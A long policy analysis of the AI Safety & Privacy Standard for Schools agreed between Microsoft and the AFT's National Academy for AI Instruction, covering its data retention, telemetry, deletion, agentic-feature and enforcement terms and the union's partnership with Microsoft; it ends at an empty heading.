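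The district decides how long Microsoft stores the essay and the conversation. It can export them at any time, for free, in common formats such as CSV or PDF. Once the district orders deletion, Microsoft has 180 days to remove them permanently from its active systems. Backup copies also have a limit of 180 days, but it is unclear whether the two periods run together or one after the other. If they run one after the other, a copy could survive for almost a year. Legal duties to preserve records and the safety exception can extend the time further. The district can ask for written confirmation when Microsoft has finished.

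The six-month limit for deleting chats is long. The Academy intends to have session data from its own use of Microsoft's products deleted when each session ends, unless it has chosen to keep the data for a specific educational purpose. Districts can also choose short retention periods, and those that adopt the Standard would be wise to check the setting rather than rely on the six-month limit.

Deleting the essay may not remove every trace of it. If a passage about self-harm helped train a safety classifier, erasing the passage will not undo its effect on the classifier. Microsoft may also have kept technical records of the girl's visit.

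### What Microsoft may do with Telemetry Data

Software companies collect telemetry to find out whether their products work. They might record how long a reply took, which button led to an error or how many people tried a new feature. The National Academy for AI Instruction defines Telemetry Data as technical and operational data that Microsoft has de-identified, so that nobody could reasonably link it to an individual student or educator. After the ninth grader's visit, a record might show that someone uploaded a 900-word document, waited six seconds and asked for a second set of comments. Few parents would object to Microsoft using this to fix a slow server.

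Microsoft may link telemetry to a particular district for purposes that include security, debugging and "product improvements". It may not use telemetry, directly or indirectly, to train generative models, profile students, personalise replies to individual students, advertise, or infer behaviour. The definition does not mention training other kinds of AI model.

The omission matters because a lot of educational software uses models that aren't generative. Such a model might estimate how hard a question is from how long pupils spend on it, rank worksheets in a search, or predict which hint will help most. The first principle forbids training "any AI model" on Covered Data, but the agreement expressly excludes Telemetry Data from that term. Microsoft could therefore argue that it may train a model of question difficulty on de-identified response times as a product improvement. The Academy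 could answer that such a model infers behaviour, or that response times are among the "behavioral signals" that the first principle protects. Both arguments are reasonable, and that ambiguity is a weakness in a clause about children's data.

The agreement is also unclear about which de-identified data stays protected. The first principle covers metadata and interaction logs and states that "De-identification is not a loophole", but the next line allows de-identified data to serve as Telemetry Data. The two are probably consistent if the content of a pupil's work stays protected in every form, while purely technical records lose protection once they are anonymous. A log of clicks, however, is both a technical record and a record of what a child did. The agreement does not list which logs belong in which category, so Microsoft will be the first to decide.

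Several of the agreement's other protections apply only to Covered Data. They include the ban on sale, the 180-day deletion limit, the duty to report breaches and the annual statement about training. Advertisers could not use the telemetry, but the agreement has no general ban on giving it to another company and no deadline for Microsoft to delete it. A district's own contract or state law may fill these gaps.

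A superintendent who reads only Microsoft's fact sheet could easily miss all of this. The fact sheet, which has the same title as the agreement, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, summarises each of the ten principles in a sentence or two and does not mention telemetry, though it does refer readers to the full text.

The telemetry clause still protects students better than the default in the Department of Education's 2014 guidance, because it at least rules out generative training and profiling. The drafters could remove most of the doubt by replacing "generative-model training" with "Training", which the agreement already defines as altering any AI model. Microsoft could still use telemetry to fix its software.

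### Can someone put the names back?

The telemetry exclusion is only as reliable as the de-identification it depends on. Sparks used the example of the essay and the teacher's letter about Maine to object to this part of the agreement.

Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues demonstrated re-identification in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). Their system uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to match anonymous writers across two collections of text. It extracts clues from each person's writing, such as an occupation or a city, then searches the other collection for people with similar clues and compares the most likely candidates in detail.

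The researchers tested the system on accounts whose correct matches they already knew. They matched users of Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles. They also matched Reddit users across film discussion groups, and the earlier and later halves of individual Reddit users' histories. At a setting where 90% of its matches were correct, the system found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best method without a language model found almost none.

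These people had a public history of posts, and one school essay would give such a system much less information. But someone inside a school would be choosing among a few hundred pupils rather than thousands of strangers.

The agreement deals with this danger quite well for prose. The essay and the teacher's letter remain Covered Data even with the names removed, so Microsoft may not train on them or sell them as anonymous text. An AI tool with access to both could still connect them, but the ban on long-term profiling limits how Microsoft could use the connection.

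Telemetry should contain no prose, but patterns of behaviour can also identify people. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied fifteen months of phone location records from 1.5 million people and found that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95% of them. Classroom records with exact times might have a similar weakness. A teacher who remembers that a girl started at 10:07 and lost her connection at 10:20 could probably find her row in the data.

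The main safeguard is the definition of Telemetry Data, which excludes any record that someone could reasonably link to a student, whatever Microsoft calls it. As re-identification gets easier, more records should therefore count as Covered Data and get its full protection. But Microsoft judges its own data, and the agreement prescribes no test, such as a minimum group size or an outside attempt to identify people in a sample. Microsoft has also not promised not to re-identify people, or to demand such a promise from anyone who receives the data, though both promises would be easy to add.

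Telemetry probably poses a much smaller risk to an individual pupil than theft of the essay itself. The risk from telemetry is also harder for anyone outside Microsoft to assess.

### Companions, decisions and actions

The fourth principle bars Microsoft from giving any user in a participating district companion-style features designed to foster emotional attachment, simulate friendship, encourage sensitive disclosures or keep students engaged for longer than a learning task requires. This would presumably rule out a chatbot with a name and a personality that asks a lonely child about her weekend. The limit on engagement may prove more useful than the rest, because consumer software companies often judge a product by how much time people spend on it.

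The ban depends on what Microsoft designs a feature to do. A student can still confide in an ordinary tutoring tool, and there is no measure of when encouragement becomes attachment. For students who do confide, Microsoft must evaluate its safeguards on subjects such as suicide, abuse and violence, including its crisis procedures. The agreement sets no minimum standard for those safeguards.

The agreement also does not guarantee that a person reviews an AI's decisions. An AI system may not make decisions for educators or students "without allowing for meaningful human review or prior approval", so a teacher must be able to review an AI's grade but might not do so. Microsoft's fact sheet has a firmer version, in which high-risk decisions require human review.

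The agreement includes a "no exceptions" list of uses that the Academy will teach educators to avoid: automated grading without human review, automated discipline, automated course placement, psychological assessment, and surveillance to predict behaviour. The list does not forbid Microsoft from building tools for these uses. A district that wants to prohibit them has to adopt its own rule.

AI that can act, rather than only answer questions, might send a message, submit homework, change a setting or buy something on a student's behalf. Microsoft must let districts turn these features off for students. Any feature that can take consequential actions outside Microsoft's own systems must be off by default. An administrator who turns it on must limit its permissions, arrange human oversight and keep a complete log of its actions.

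The default is less clear inside Microsoft's systems, where many schools do much of their work. The off-by-default rule would apply to an AI tool that submitted an application to a college's website, but might not apply to one that handed in an assignment through Microsoft's own software. The agreement later requires the district's explicit approval for "any such capability", which could refer to both cases or only to the first. Safety functions can stay on by default, but they may not take consequential action outside Microsoft's systems without human review or controls that the district has approved.

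Districts can also enable or disable whole products by grade, age and type of use, with stricter settings for children under 13. A district that bans student-facing AI in its lower grades, as New York has done, could use these controls to enforce the ban. Microsoft must give notice of any new feature that collects new kinds of data or takes new kinds of action, and let administrators manage it. The length of notice required is uncertain, because the principle sets no period but the Academy's checklist at the back of the agreement refers to "required 30-day notices".

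The eighth principle requires Microsoft to fund, within 12 months, an independent, peer-reviewed study of how AI products in schools perform for different groups of students. The Academy or an academic institution will choose the researchers, and Microsoft may not edit or delay their work. But the agreement does not authorise Microsoft to use Covered Data for the study, so the researchers will have to rely on public datasets, separately authorised research, aggregate findings or artificial data. This restriction protects students' privacy but makes it harder to discover, for example, that an AI tutor serves dyslexic pupils badly, because researchers can't examine those pupils' conversations with it. The drafters evidently accepted this trade-off, which seems reasonable given how sensitive the conversations are.

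### What families receive

The seventh principle gives Microsoft 90 days from the signing, until 6 December 2026, to produce a plain-language guide and answers to common questions. The guide must describe the main features of Microsoft's educational products, whether they are on or off by default, and what administrators can control. Microsoft must meet with the Academy and consider its comments in good faith, but does not need its approval. Microsoft must also offer webinars and work with the Academy to update the materials every year.

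Microsoft published its guide, "Understanding AI for Schools", on 2 December, four days before the deadline. According to THE Journal's article on the guide, school IT staff can restrict students to the Study and Learn mode of Copilot Chat. This blocks the general-purpose Copilot features and also applies to Copilot Chat inside Edge, Microsoft's web browser.

Microsoft had announced this option a month earlier in *Lock Copilot Chat to just Study and Learn Agent's tutoring mode* and attributed it to strong demand from customers. Many parents will probably care more about this option than about encryption. The agreement requires controls by grade, age and use, but none of its ten principles directly addresses the worry that AI will do pupils' work for them.

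The guide has little contractual force. Under the agreement, it is general information, not a warranty or a commitment, and only the Academy can complain if Microsoft fails to produce adequate materials. Spelhaug described the Standard's terms as "commitments schools can hold us to", which is fair for the rules on data but not for the guide. If parents read in the guide that a feature was off by default when it was on, they would have to rely on consumer protection law or some other promise in the district's contract.

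The title of the seventh principle also includes "meaningful consent", but the principle gives no procedure for obtaining it. Families get information and a way to ask questions, and most of the questions will go to the district because Microsoft acts as a "processor", a company that handles data on its customer's instructions. Only a "controller", which decides for itself how to use data, must answer families directly.

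The agreement's only rule on parental consent, in the second principle, covers children under 13. Where the law requires consent, the district must obtain it or decide which products to disable. A mother who doesn't want her 15-year-old to use the writing tool has to persuade the school, because the agreement gives her no right to refuse.

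## Who can enforce the agreement, and what does it leave out?

A district can sue Microsoft over most of the agreement's terms if it has added them to its own contract with the company, but not otherwise. By early December, few districts had even asked for them. The Academy can also enforce the agreement, though usually through a slower process, and families have almost no rights under it. The agreement is labeled "Fully Enforceable" on its cover, and Weingarten called it "iron-clad" in the AFT's announcement.

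### How a district adopts the terms

Microsoft had 90 days from the signing to make the protections available to any district that wanted them, and it began offering them on 1 November 2026. The trade news site K-12 Dive reports that districts don't have to wait for their contracts to come up for renewal, and THE Journal adds that they don't have to buy anything more.

The terms can go into the district's data privacy agreement, its licence or a separate addendum. Their wording can differ from the original as long as they protect students at least as well. This is convenient for a district that already has a privacy agreement, but its lawyer should compare Microsoft's version with the thirty pages Weingarten signed. The lawyer should also settle which one prevails if the documents conflict. Otherwise an older clause that lets Microsoft use data to improve its services might undermine the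 new ban on training.

Some of the most useful paperwork goes only to the Academy, including the annual statement about training and the results of security tests. A district that wants its own copies should ask for them in writing.

The text that the National Academy for AI Instruction and Microsoft signed applies the ten principles to products that Microsoft provides to a customer "who has opted in". But Gioino reported Smith as saying that the protections would take effect on 1 November for every district Microsoft works with, even if the district did nothing, and Gecker reported a similar remark. Smith may have meant that Microsoft would run its school products the same way for everyone, which would be simpler than keeping two sets of rules for one chatbot. That would be good for pupils, but a district that had signed nothing could not sue under the Standard if Microsoft later changed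 its practice.

About two dozen districts had expressed interest by 2 December, Spelhaug told Keierleber. The United States has roughly 13,000 school districts, so even if all two dozen sign, fewer than one in 500 will have the protections. The process had been open for a month, and a contract change may have to pass a district's lawyers and its school board, so it is early to call this a failure. Microsoft could put the terms into its standard education contract, which would spare districts the contract change and make Smith's description true.

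### Which products the terms cover

If a school adopts the terms, they apply only to Microsoft products that use generative AI, are made mainly for education, and have users who sign in under an agreement with the school. The definition excludes general-purpose products for productivity, collaboration, communication, search, cloud computing, software development and workplace assistance, even if a school licenses them. The agreement doesn't list products, so a district has to apply the definition itself or ask Microsoft.

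Word, Outlook and Teams are general-purpose products, so the Standard would not normally protect an essay a pupil simply typed in Word. An educational AI feature in one of these products might qualify, because the definition includes "features" as well as services. Learning Zone, which Microsoft aims at classrooms, probably qualifies wherever it uses generative AI. The parties evidently thought Speaker Coach qualified, because they wrote an exemption for it.

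It is less clear whether the agreement covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that works inside Microsoft's office programs. It closely fits the exclusion for workplace assistance. Microsoft has an "academic offering" of Copilot, but selling an office assistant to schools doesn't necessarily make it a product designed for them.

Students also use Copilot Chat, which became generally available to teenagers in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Empowering educators with AI innovation and insights* (2025). Its Study and Learn mode is clearly educational, and THE Journal distinguishes that mode from "general-purpose Copilot features". If the contract draws the same line, a 15-year-old who switches modes and pastes in the same essay could lose the Standard's protection. A district could avoid this problem by locking students into Study and Learn.

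Seattle shows why a list would help. Worobec and Cruickshank (2026) reported in *SPS Takes Microsoft Money to Push Generative AI in Classrooms* that the city's public schools had accepted a $75,000 grant from Microsoft and three years of Copilot for teachers, staff and high school students. A Seattle parent would need to know which Copilot products her son uses and whether the district has added the terms to find out if the Standard's ban on training applies to his work. She could reasonably expect the district to have both answers in writing.

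Software from other companies is mostly outside the agreement. Sparks names Khanmigo, an AI tutor, and PowerSchool, which makes student-records software, as examples of vendors that would have to meet the security rules when handling data. The agreement's text supports this only if the vendor processes the data as Microsoft's subcontractor. If a district buys a tutor directly from another company, that company's contract governs the data, even if the tutor runs on Microsoft's cloud.

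Privacy laws and a district's other contract terms still apply to pupils' Word documents, so the exclusion does not mean that Microsoft trains AI on them. Microsoft also has a reason to resist special school rules for software that it also sells to banks and hospitals. But it already knows which accounts belong to schools, and parents would find a ban on training with anything produced under a school login easier to understand than one that depends on each product's main purpose.

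### What a district can do about a violation

Once a district has the terms in its contract, it can end the contract if Microsoft commits a material (serious) breach and fails to fix it. The district can also seek damages or a court injunction ordering Microsoft to stop the violation.

A district's existing Microsoft contract may limit its right to damages. The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement gives a district whatever remedies are available under that contract or the law. It sets no minimum payment or penalty per pupil, and it does not remove any limit on liability that the district has already accepted. Software companies commonly cap what they owe a customer, often at about a year's fees, and refuse to pay for indirect losses. If a district's licence has such a cap, the cap will probably apply to the new privacy terms unless the district negotiates an exception.

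A cap based on fees would be especially low for a product the district gets for free. Microsoft advertises some AI features for schools as available "at no additional cost". Even without a cap, a court would have to put a dollar value on the district's loss, which is hard to do when a company trains a model on pupils' essays. The district could more easily claim the cost of investigating, informing families and moving to another supplier.

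Ending the contract puts more pressure on Microsoft, but it is disruptive for a district that uses the company's software for email, documents and lessons. The agreement makes leaving somewhat easier. Microsoft must allow free export of the data and must not put up technical or contractual barriers that materially impede a move.

A district can also cancel a product without proving a violation if Microsoft hires a new subcontractor to handle Covered Data. The district can object on reasonable privacy, security or compliance grounds, and Microsoft must try in good faith to resolve the objection. If the district still does not approve, it can cancel the affected product without a fee, as long as it gives notice in time.

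### What the Academy can do

The Academy can enforce commitments that no district can, such as the duty to fund a study of fairness. If it believes that Microsoft has broken the agreement, the two must first discuss a remedy in good faith. Microsoft then has whatever time is "reasonable under the circumstances" to fix the problem. While Microsoft is working diligently on a fix, the Academy cannot revoke its participation just because the fix is unfinished. If they disagree about whether Microsoft broke the agreement or how long the fix should take, senior representatives must consult before any revocation.

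None of this has a final deadline, although the agreement sets deadlines elsewhere. If a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into Microsoft's systems) finds a serious weakness, Microsoft must repair it within 30 days. It has 90 days to repair a medium one. A similar limit on curing violations, even a generous one, would strengthen the Academy's position considerably.

Revocation would mainly hurt Microsoft's reputation. The company would have to stop presenting itself as a participant and post a notice on its public trust page, which lists its certifications and past security incidents. The Academy and the AFT could announce the revocation, usually after giving Microsoft five business days to comment on their statement. Schools could keep using the products, and the terms would stay in force in the contracts of districts that had adopted them.

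Microsoft's fact sheet therefore overstates the sanction when it says providers must fix violations "or AI use is paused or ended". The Academy can pause its own use of a product, and a district can end its own contract, but neither can withdraw the product from other schools.

The most serious cases are exempt from the slow procedure. The Academy, the AFT or a district, as applicable, can go to court at once if it reasonably needs an order to stop forbidden training, keep Covered Data from being illegally used or leaked, or prevent serious ongoing harm or a serious danger to students. A judge would still want evidence, but Microsoft could not insist on months of consultation first. This exception is the best support in the text for Weingarten's claim that the agreement has "real teeth".

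The AFT also has a protection that the Standard does not require for districts. If a district or a user of one of the products sues the AFT or the Academy over a claim arising directly from the product's use, Microsoft must defend them and pay any damages or any settlement it approves. A union would understandably not want to pay for the failures of software it did not make, but Microsoft controls the defence, and the AFT must give it reasonable assistance. If parents sued the union after a leak, the union could have to cooperate with Microsoft in court while deciding whether to revoke the company's participation.

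### What families can do

Families are not parties to the agreement. Neither they nor districts can enforce the duty to publish a plain-language guide or the duty to fund the fairness study. Only the Academy can complain about the guide, and only the Academy or the AFT can complain about the study. Either complaint must go through the consultation procedure. The fact sheet still lists both duties among "10 contractually enforceable protections for schools".

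The rest of the agreement neither bars families from suing nor gives them the right to sue. American courts sometimes let an outsider enforce a contract that was made for their benefit, and a parent could cite the preamble, which gives "children come first" as the only reason for the agreement. Microsoft would answer that the text names the district and the Academy as the enforcers. A parent with an ordinary income is unlikely to pay a lawyer to test this in court.

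In practice, a parent would ask the district to act, and the district might not want a dispute with a company that supplies most of its software. Mulgrew correctly named districts when he said in the AFT's release that the agreement lets them "seek damages from bad actors". The release's headline claim that the agreement "Hands Parents and Educators Control" exaggerates how much control parents get.

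### Audits, certifications and an exemption

The AFT told Gecker that the agreement requires outside audits for compliance. Under the heading "Third-Party Audits", however, the text asks for certifications that large technology companies often obtain anyway:

- SOC 2 Type II, an auditor's report on whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time
- ISO 27001, for managing information security
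- ISO 27701, for managing privacy
- ISO 42001 or an equivalent, for managing AI
- FedRAMP Moderate, a federal security authorisation, but only if a particular customer or use requires it

Security certifications are worth having, since a company with poor security cannot keep its privacy promises. But an auditor who certifies a company's security management doesn't necessarily check whether a pupil's essay ended up in a training set. The closest thing to an audit of the training ban applies to the safety exception. On request, Microsoft must keep records showing that it used data only for permitted safety purposes, and make them reasonably available for review. For everything else, the main evidence is a statement from a Microsoft officer.

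Microsoft also had not completed an independent assessment for one of the certifications, ISO 42001, when it signed. It aims to finish by 31 December 2027, almost sixteen months after signing. The agreement allows this as long as the company is actively pursuing the certification and has named a target date, so missing the date would not clearly be a violation. The gap is easier to excuse because ISO published the standard only in 2023, but it covers AI management, where parents would most want an outside opinion.

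The other entries are less worrying. The ISO 27001 and 27701 certificates for Microsoft 365 run until July 2027. The last SOC 2 renewal listed was in September 2025, and a letter covered the gap until August 2026. That cover had just run out by the signing on 7 September, but a new report was presumably on its way. FedRAMP authorisation is "not available" for Microsoft's education products, which matters only to customers that require it.

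The exemption for Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress is reasonable on the whole, but loosely worded. It covers all the prohibited data practices, including long-term profiling, although a tool of this kind only needs permission to analyse a student's voice. The condition that the tools process only what coaching requires narrows the exemption, and the ban on AI training still applies to the recordings.

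### When the agreement ends

The ten principles are in force for two years from the signing, until September 2028, and continue after that only if both sides renew them in writing. Microsoft can leave earlier, for any reason, with 60 days' notice. A later clause makes the length of the agreement unclear because it ties it to "the applicable service agreement" and doesn't mention two years.

If Microsoft left the agreement, little should change at first for a district that has already adopted the terms, because they are part of the district's own contract. At renewal, however, Microsoft might no longer offer them. A district that had not yet adopted the terms could lose the chance to do so. If Seattle's three years of Copilot began this autumn, they will end about a year after the current Standard does.

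Two months is short notice for a school system, which may need longer to choose new software. But an exit clause probably made it easier for Microsoft to sign, and leaving would attract the kind of publicity the company signed the agreement to avoid.

Several duties continue after the end:

- Microsoft may never train AI on the Covered Data it collected, apart from the safety exception.
- It may never sell the data.
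- It must delete data when the district tells it to, for two years or until it no longer holds any, whichever is later.
- It must report data breaches, but two clauses disagree about how long.

The permanent ban on training is the strongest of these. Without it, a company could wait for a contract to expire and then use years of stored schoolwork. With it, a district that leaves Microsoft in 2029 could still object if the company trained on its pupils' essays in 2035. Deleting the essays when the district leaves would be safer, because the district could object only if it found out about the training.

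The ninth and tenth principles conflict on how long Microsoft must notify districts of breaches, probably by mistake. Under the ninth, the duty lasts as long as Microsoft or a subcontractor holds the data or can access it. Under the tenth, it lasts for two years or until Microsoft no longer holds any data, whichever comes first. Suppose a district's contract ends in June 2028, a lawsuit requires Microsoft to keep some files, and a hacker steals them in 2031. Microsoft would have to tell the district under the ninth principle but not under the tenth.

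Sparks described the duty as permanent, which is closer to the ninth principle. A court might also prefer that reading, because the agreement's guiding rule is to protect students "when in doubt". State laws on data breaches might require a notice either way. A district can settle the matter by copying only the longer period into its own contract.

### If a district's data trains a model

In an invented case, a former employee tells a district in June 2027 that Microsoft used its pupils' tutoring conversations from the previous November to improve a general-purpose model. A district may be most likely to find out through a tip like this, since the model itself would rarely show what data it was trained on.

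If the district adopted the terms before November, it should first check that the pupils were using a covered product, then tell Microsoft to preserve the evidence. Microsoft has to keep logs of who accessed Covered Data, but only for 180 days, so the logs from November may already be gone. The district should also secure a copy of the conversations before ordering Microsoft to delete them.

Microsoft might reply that it was using the conversations to improve a safety feature, but it would then have to show that it had met the conditions of that exception. It might also argue that it had used only Telemetry Data, though that argument would be weak if the training set contained what pupils had written.

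The duty to report a data breach within 72 hours might not have applied to Microsoft's own engineers opening the files for training. The agreement defines a breach as unauthorised access to Covered Data, or its unauthorised disclosure, alteration or destruction, which fits a hacker better than an employee. The district could argue that nobody had authorised the engineers to open the files for that purpose, but a definition that mentioned misuse would be safer.

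If the training was still under way, the district could ask a court to stop it immediately. Otherwise it would demand a cure, but the agreement does not specify one. Deleting the conversations would not undo the training, and Microsoft would surely resist the cost of retraining a model for one district. If Microsoft offered only to delete the files and promise better controls, the district could argue that the violation remained uncured, end the contract and seek damages up to any cap. The district should also tell the Academy, which could press for a wider remedy if other districts were affected.

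A district that never adopted the terms would have to start from its ordinary Microsoft contract, which might contain useful protections. Northshore School District's *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement* (2024), for example, is a separate student data contract between Microsoft and the Washington State district, signed two years before the Standard existed. Whether a contract of that kind prohibits the training depends on its wording. The Academy could not easily help, because Microsoft is bound to follow the ten principles only for customers that have opted in.

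The district could also turn to the law. FERPA's limits on the use of student records might apply, but its penalties fall mainly on schools. In a state with a law like California's, the attorney general might act. If any of the pupils were under 13, the FTC could investigate and demand the deletion of the model, a remedy the Standard doesn't mention. Smith's public statement that the protections would reach every district might help a regulator argue that Microsoft had misled its customers.

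The two districts' positions would be more similar if a hacker had stolen the conversations. Microsoft's ordinary data protection addendum already promises notice of a security incident within 72 hours, according to The Language Firm's *The Vendor Language Brief*. That period starts when Microsoft officially declares an incident. Under the Standard, the notice period starts earlier, when the company becomes aware of a reasonably suspected breach.

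The second district could still adopt the terms in June 2027, because districts can ask for them at any time. Microsoft would then have to stop using the old conversations for training, since the ban also covers data already collected. But the district probably could not claim damages under the Standard for what Microsoft did in November.

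## Why did a teachers' union and Microsoft join forces, and what does it signal?

The AFT wanted protections that Congress had not passed and that its local unions could not easily win from school districts. Microsoft wanted parents and districts to trust its AI while some districts were switching AI off. The two organisations had also worked together for almost three years before they signed the Standard, and Microsoft was paying for more than half of the union's AI training centre.

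### From labour summits to a training academy

The relationship began on 11 December 2023, when Microsoft announced a partnership on AI with the AFL-CIO, a federation of 60 unions that includes the AFT. According to Microsoft (2023), the partners would teach workers about AI, bring workers' views to the people developing it, and promote public policies together. They also adopted a neutrality framework, which committed both sides to respect employees' right to join a union. Microsoft already had a neutrality agreement with the Communications Workers of America that covered video game workers at Activision and ZeniMax.

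Under the partnership, Microsoft would host "labor summits" where workers could meet its developers, but the announcement did not oblige it to change any product as a result. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a critical history of the union's dealings with technology companies, says the summits would "supposedly" help to design worker-centred technology. The industry and labour observers in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft AI Deal With AFL-CIO Is Step to Broader Standards* (2023) were more hopeful, and thought the deal could lead to national standards for AI at work. The relationship eventually produced a national standard, though it mainly covered pupils' data.

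The AFT's part in the 2023 announcement was only to explore joint work with Microsoft on career and technical education. But *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (Gecker, 2025) reports that Weingarten also met Smith that year to discuss a partnership. "We went to them — they didn't come to us," Weingarten said. In a September 2026 clip, *Randi Weingarten Details Agreement with Microsoft* (Grabien), she traces the Academy and the privacy agreement to the AFL-CIO's relationship with the company.

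In 2024 the AFT published guardrails for using AI and other advanced technology in schools. In a 2026 press release, the union said that this first edition contained nine core principles, but it added three of them in *Commonsense Guardrails for Using Advanced Technology in Schools* (2025). The first principle is to maximise safety and privacy, even if that means losing some educational opportunities. Under others, teachers should choose the technology they use, and it must not replace contact between teachers and pupils. The document also includes a warning to schools not to become too dependent on one provider, which fits awkwardly with the union's Microsoft partnership.

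The guardrails were guidance, so software companies did not have to follow them. The 2025 edition said that little could be expected from the federal government and that educators' "only hope" for clear guidance lay with state and local governments. By then the union was also working with the industry. In August 2024, it had held a symposium with Microsoft that brought 200 educators and school staff together with AI researchers, software developers, and representatives of students and parents.

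In July 2025 the AFT announced the Academy. Microsoft promised $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI $8 million in funding and $2 million in technical resources, and Anthropic $500,000. Microsoft is providing about 54% of the $23 million total. The union plans to train 400,000 teachers over the five years, so the total comes to less than $60 per teacher. It chose New York City for the first training hub and hopes to open at least two more.

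Weingarten told Gecker that the union needed the companies because "there is no one else who is helping us with this". In August 2025 she told a conference that the union had approached only companies it thought would understand its values, Route Fifty reported. One of her fears was that a teacher might carelessly enter data that ended up with Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency.

A privacy agreement was part of the plan from the start. In a July 2025 interview, *AFT's Randi Weingarten on Kids' Screen Time, AI, and Engaging Conservatives* (Sparks, 2025), Weingarten said that individual teachers lacked the power to protect their students' data, so the union needed agreements with the companies on privacy, safety and ethics. The contract for her own new book already barred anyone from using the text to train AI.

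### The May speech and the negotiations

Weingarten's message to the companies was less friendly on 27 May 2026, when she set out ten proposals for schools in *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on* (Weingarten, 2026). She proposed banning screens for the youngest pupils, even for tests, unless there was a compelling reason such as a pupil's special needs. She would keep student-facing AI out of elementary schools and allow older students to use it only under an educator's supervision.

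She also proposed a "tech tax" on large technology companies, to make them pay for harms such as lost jobs. It could apply to their earnings, some of their operations, their hardware or their data processing. The rest of the plan mostly concerned schools, including more hands-on learning, better funding and a research consortium independent of the industry.

The tax would presumably fall on the Academy's largest funder. Weingarten said in the speech that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed "in principle" to the union's "overarching tenets and standards". A union spokesperson then told Chalkbeat that this did not include the tax, because the union had not asked the companies about it (*Randi Weingarten backs crackdown on classroom technology*, 2026). Chalkbeat also noted that a day earlier, Newark's school district had publicised a visit by Weingarten to see how its elementary students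 used Khanmigo, an AI tutor. Her plan would keep such a tool away from children of that age.

Tech Policy Press called the speech a pivot and linked it to growing pressure from parents. In Los Angeles, for example, the school board voted in April to restrict devices after parents and teachers campaigned for more than a year. That pressure probably influenced Weingarten, but her view changed less suddenly than "pivot" suggests. In July 2025, she told Sparks that schools would have to start reconsidering their reliance on screens.

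The speech may also have helped the union in its negotiations. Weingarten said that companies that refused a binding privacy standard "must be prohibited from working in our schools", which gave them a reason to take the standard seriously. She told Sparks that companies were slow to sign at the time because they would have to change their products.

In July, delegates to the AFT's convention adopted Weingarten's AI plan, according to Education Week's *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (2026). Weingarten, Mulgrew and Smith announced the Standard on 9 September, after what the AFT called "months of intense negotiations" and about a week after New York City announced its moratorium on student-facing AI. The moratorium came too late to explain why Microsoft was negotiating, though it may have sped up the signing.

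### What the union gains

In the September clip, Weingarten says the union worked with Microsoft because it had to assure parents and teachers that data would be safe, and could not do so without the companies that run the infrastructure. In an example Mulgrew gave Gioino, a parent with two jobs sees a teacher using AI and asks what is happening to her child's data, and the teacher cannot tell her.

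Ordinary collective bargaining would not have given that teacher an answer. A local union negotiates with a school district over pay and working conditions. The district can promise not to discipline a teacher based on an algorithm's output, but it cannot promise what Microsoft will do with a chat log unless Microsoft has agreed to it. Local unions would have to persuade thousands of districts to reopen their software contracts. By negotiating directly with Microsoft, the AFT got a single text that any of them can use.

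The agreement also benefits the union's own members. In her May speech, Weingarten said employers should protect workers' intellectual property when they sign contracts with AI companies. The ban on training covers lesson plans, so a district that adopts the Standard gives teachers part of that protection.

The union may also have motives that can be inferred but not easily proved. Free training is a benefit it can offer members, and it has more influence if technology companies have to consult it than if it only issues statements. It may also want to protect teachers' jobs. Weingarten said in August 2025, "We're not worried about being replaced", but AFT's *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction* lists job security among the things AI could undermine. At a workshop in San Antonio that September, a teacher asked whether AI would replace them. Helping to write the rules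 for classroom AI puts the union in a better position to resist the replacement of teachers, although neither Weingarten nor Mulgrew has given this as a reason for the privacy agreement.

### What Microsoft gains

Smith told reporters in September that the agreement needed audits and legal enforcement so that people could "have confidence in the technology that their kids may use", according to Sparks. Spelhaug gave Keierleber a similar explanation. Gecker reported that Microsoft had acted in response to a growing backlash against AI and screen time.

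A teachers' union is an unusually useful ally for a company with this problem. Parents who distrust a software vendor may still trust their child's teacher, and teachers largely decide whether anyone uses the software a district has bought. Neither Smith nor Spelhaug has said Microsoft chose the AFT for this reason, but Gecker's 2025 article described the grants as a chance for the companies to get into schools and win over students.

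Microsoft's competitors want the same opportunity. Educating All Learners' *Teachers Want 'Guardrails and Guidance' on AI Use, Experts Tell Congress* reported that Google had announced a plan to provide AI training for 6 million teachers. Microsoft's grant to the AFT makes up about 0.3% of its $4 billion programme of training, research and free AI tools.

The *Time* op-ed lets Smith call for privacy rules without appearing to speak only for a company that sells software to schools, and it lets Weingarten show that a very large company is willing to accept such rules. Microsoft and the AFL-CIO had said in 2023 that they would promote policies together, so a joint article was not a big change.

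### Can the Academy police its main funder?

The Trotskyist *World Socialist Web Site* made the most detailed attack on the alliance in *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026). Its main complaint is that Microsoft signed the Standard with a body that Microsoft funds.

The complaint is accurate, and it matters because the Academy polices the agreement after the signing, although certifying Microsoft's security is a job for outside auditors. To revoke Microsoft's participation, the Academy would have to accuse its largest donor in public. The five-year grant should run until about the middle of 2030, so the Academy will still be receiving Microsoft's money in 2028, when it has to decide whether the Standard deserves renewal.

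Weingarten has defended the companies' conduct, telling Sparks in May that they had "kept their promises" not to influence the training curriculum. Under the terms of the grants, educators design and lead the courses, and the union owns the materials. This is some reassurance, but it comes from the union receiving the money and covers only the teaching. She also said it before there was a Standard to enforce.

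The union's conduct since accepting the grants is better evidence. It called for a tax on its funders, asked schools to keep their products away from young children, and negotiated a ban on training that is stricter than federal law. A union that Microsoft had bought would be unlikely to do all that. Enforcement will be a harder test of its independence, because a donor's influence can keep a complaint from being filed, and outsiders would have no way of noticing.

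In her May speech, Weingarten said that research on AI in schools "should not be paid for by the industries whose products are being researched". The Standard still requires Microsoft to pay for the fairness study, though it shields the researchers from the company's influence. The Academy has no similar protection when it acts as an enforcer. The AFT could fix this by funding the enforcement work from members' dues or a foundation grant, which would cost little compared with $23 million.

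### Is the union helping to sell AI?

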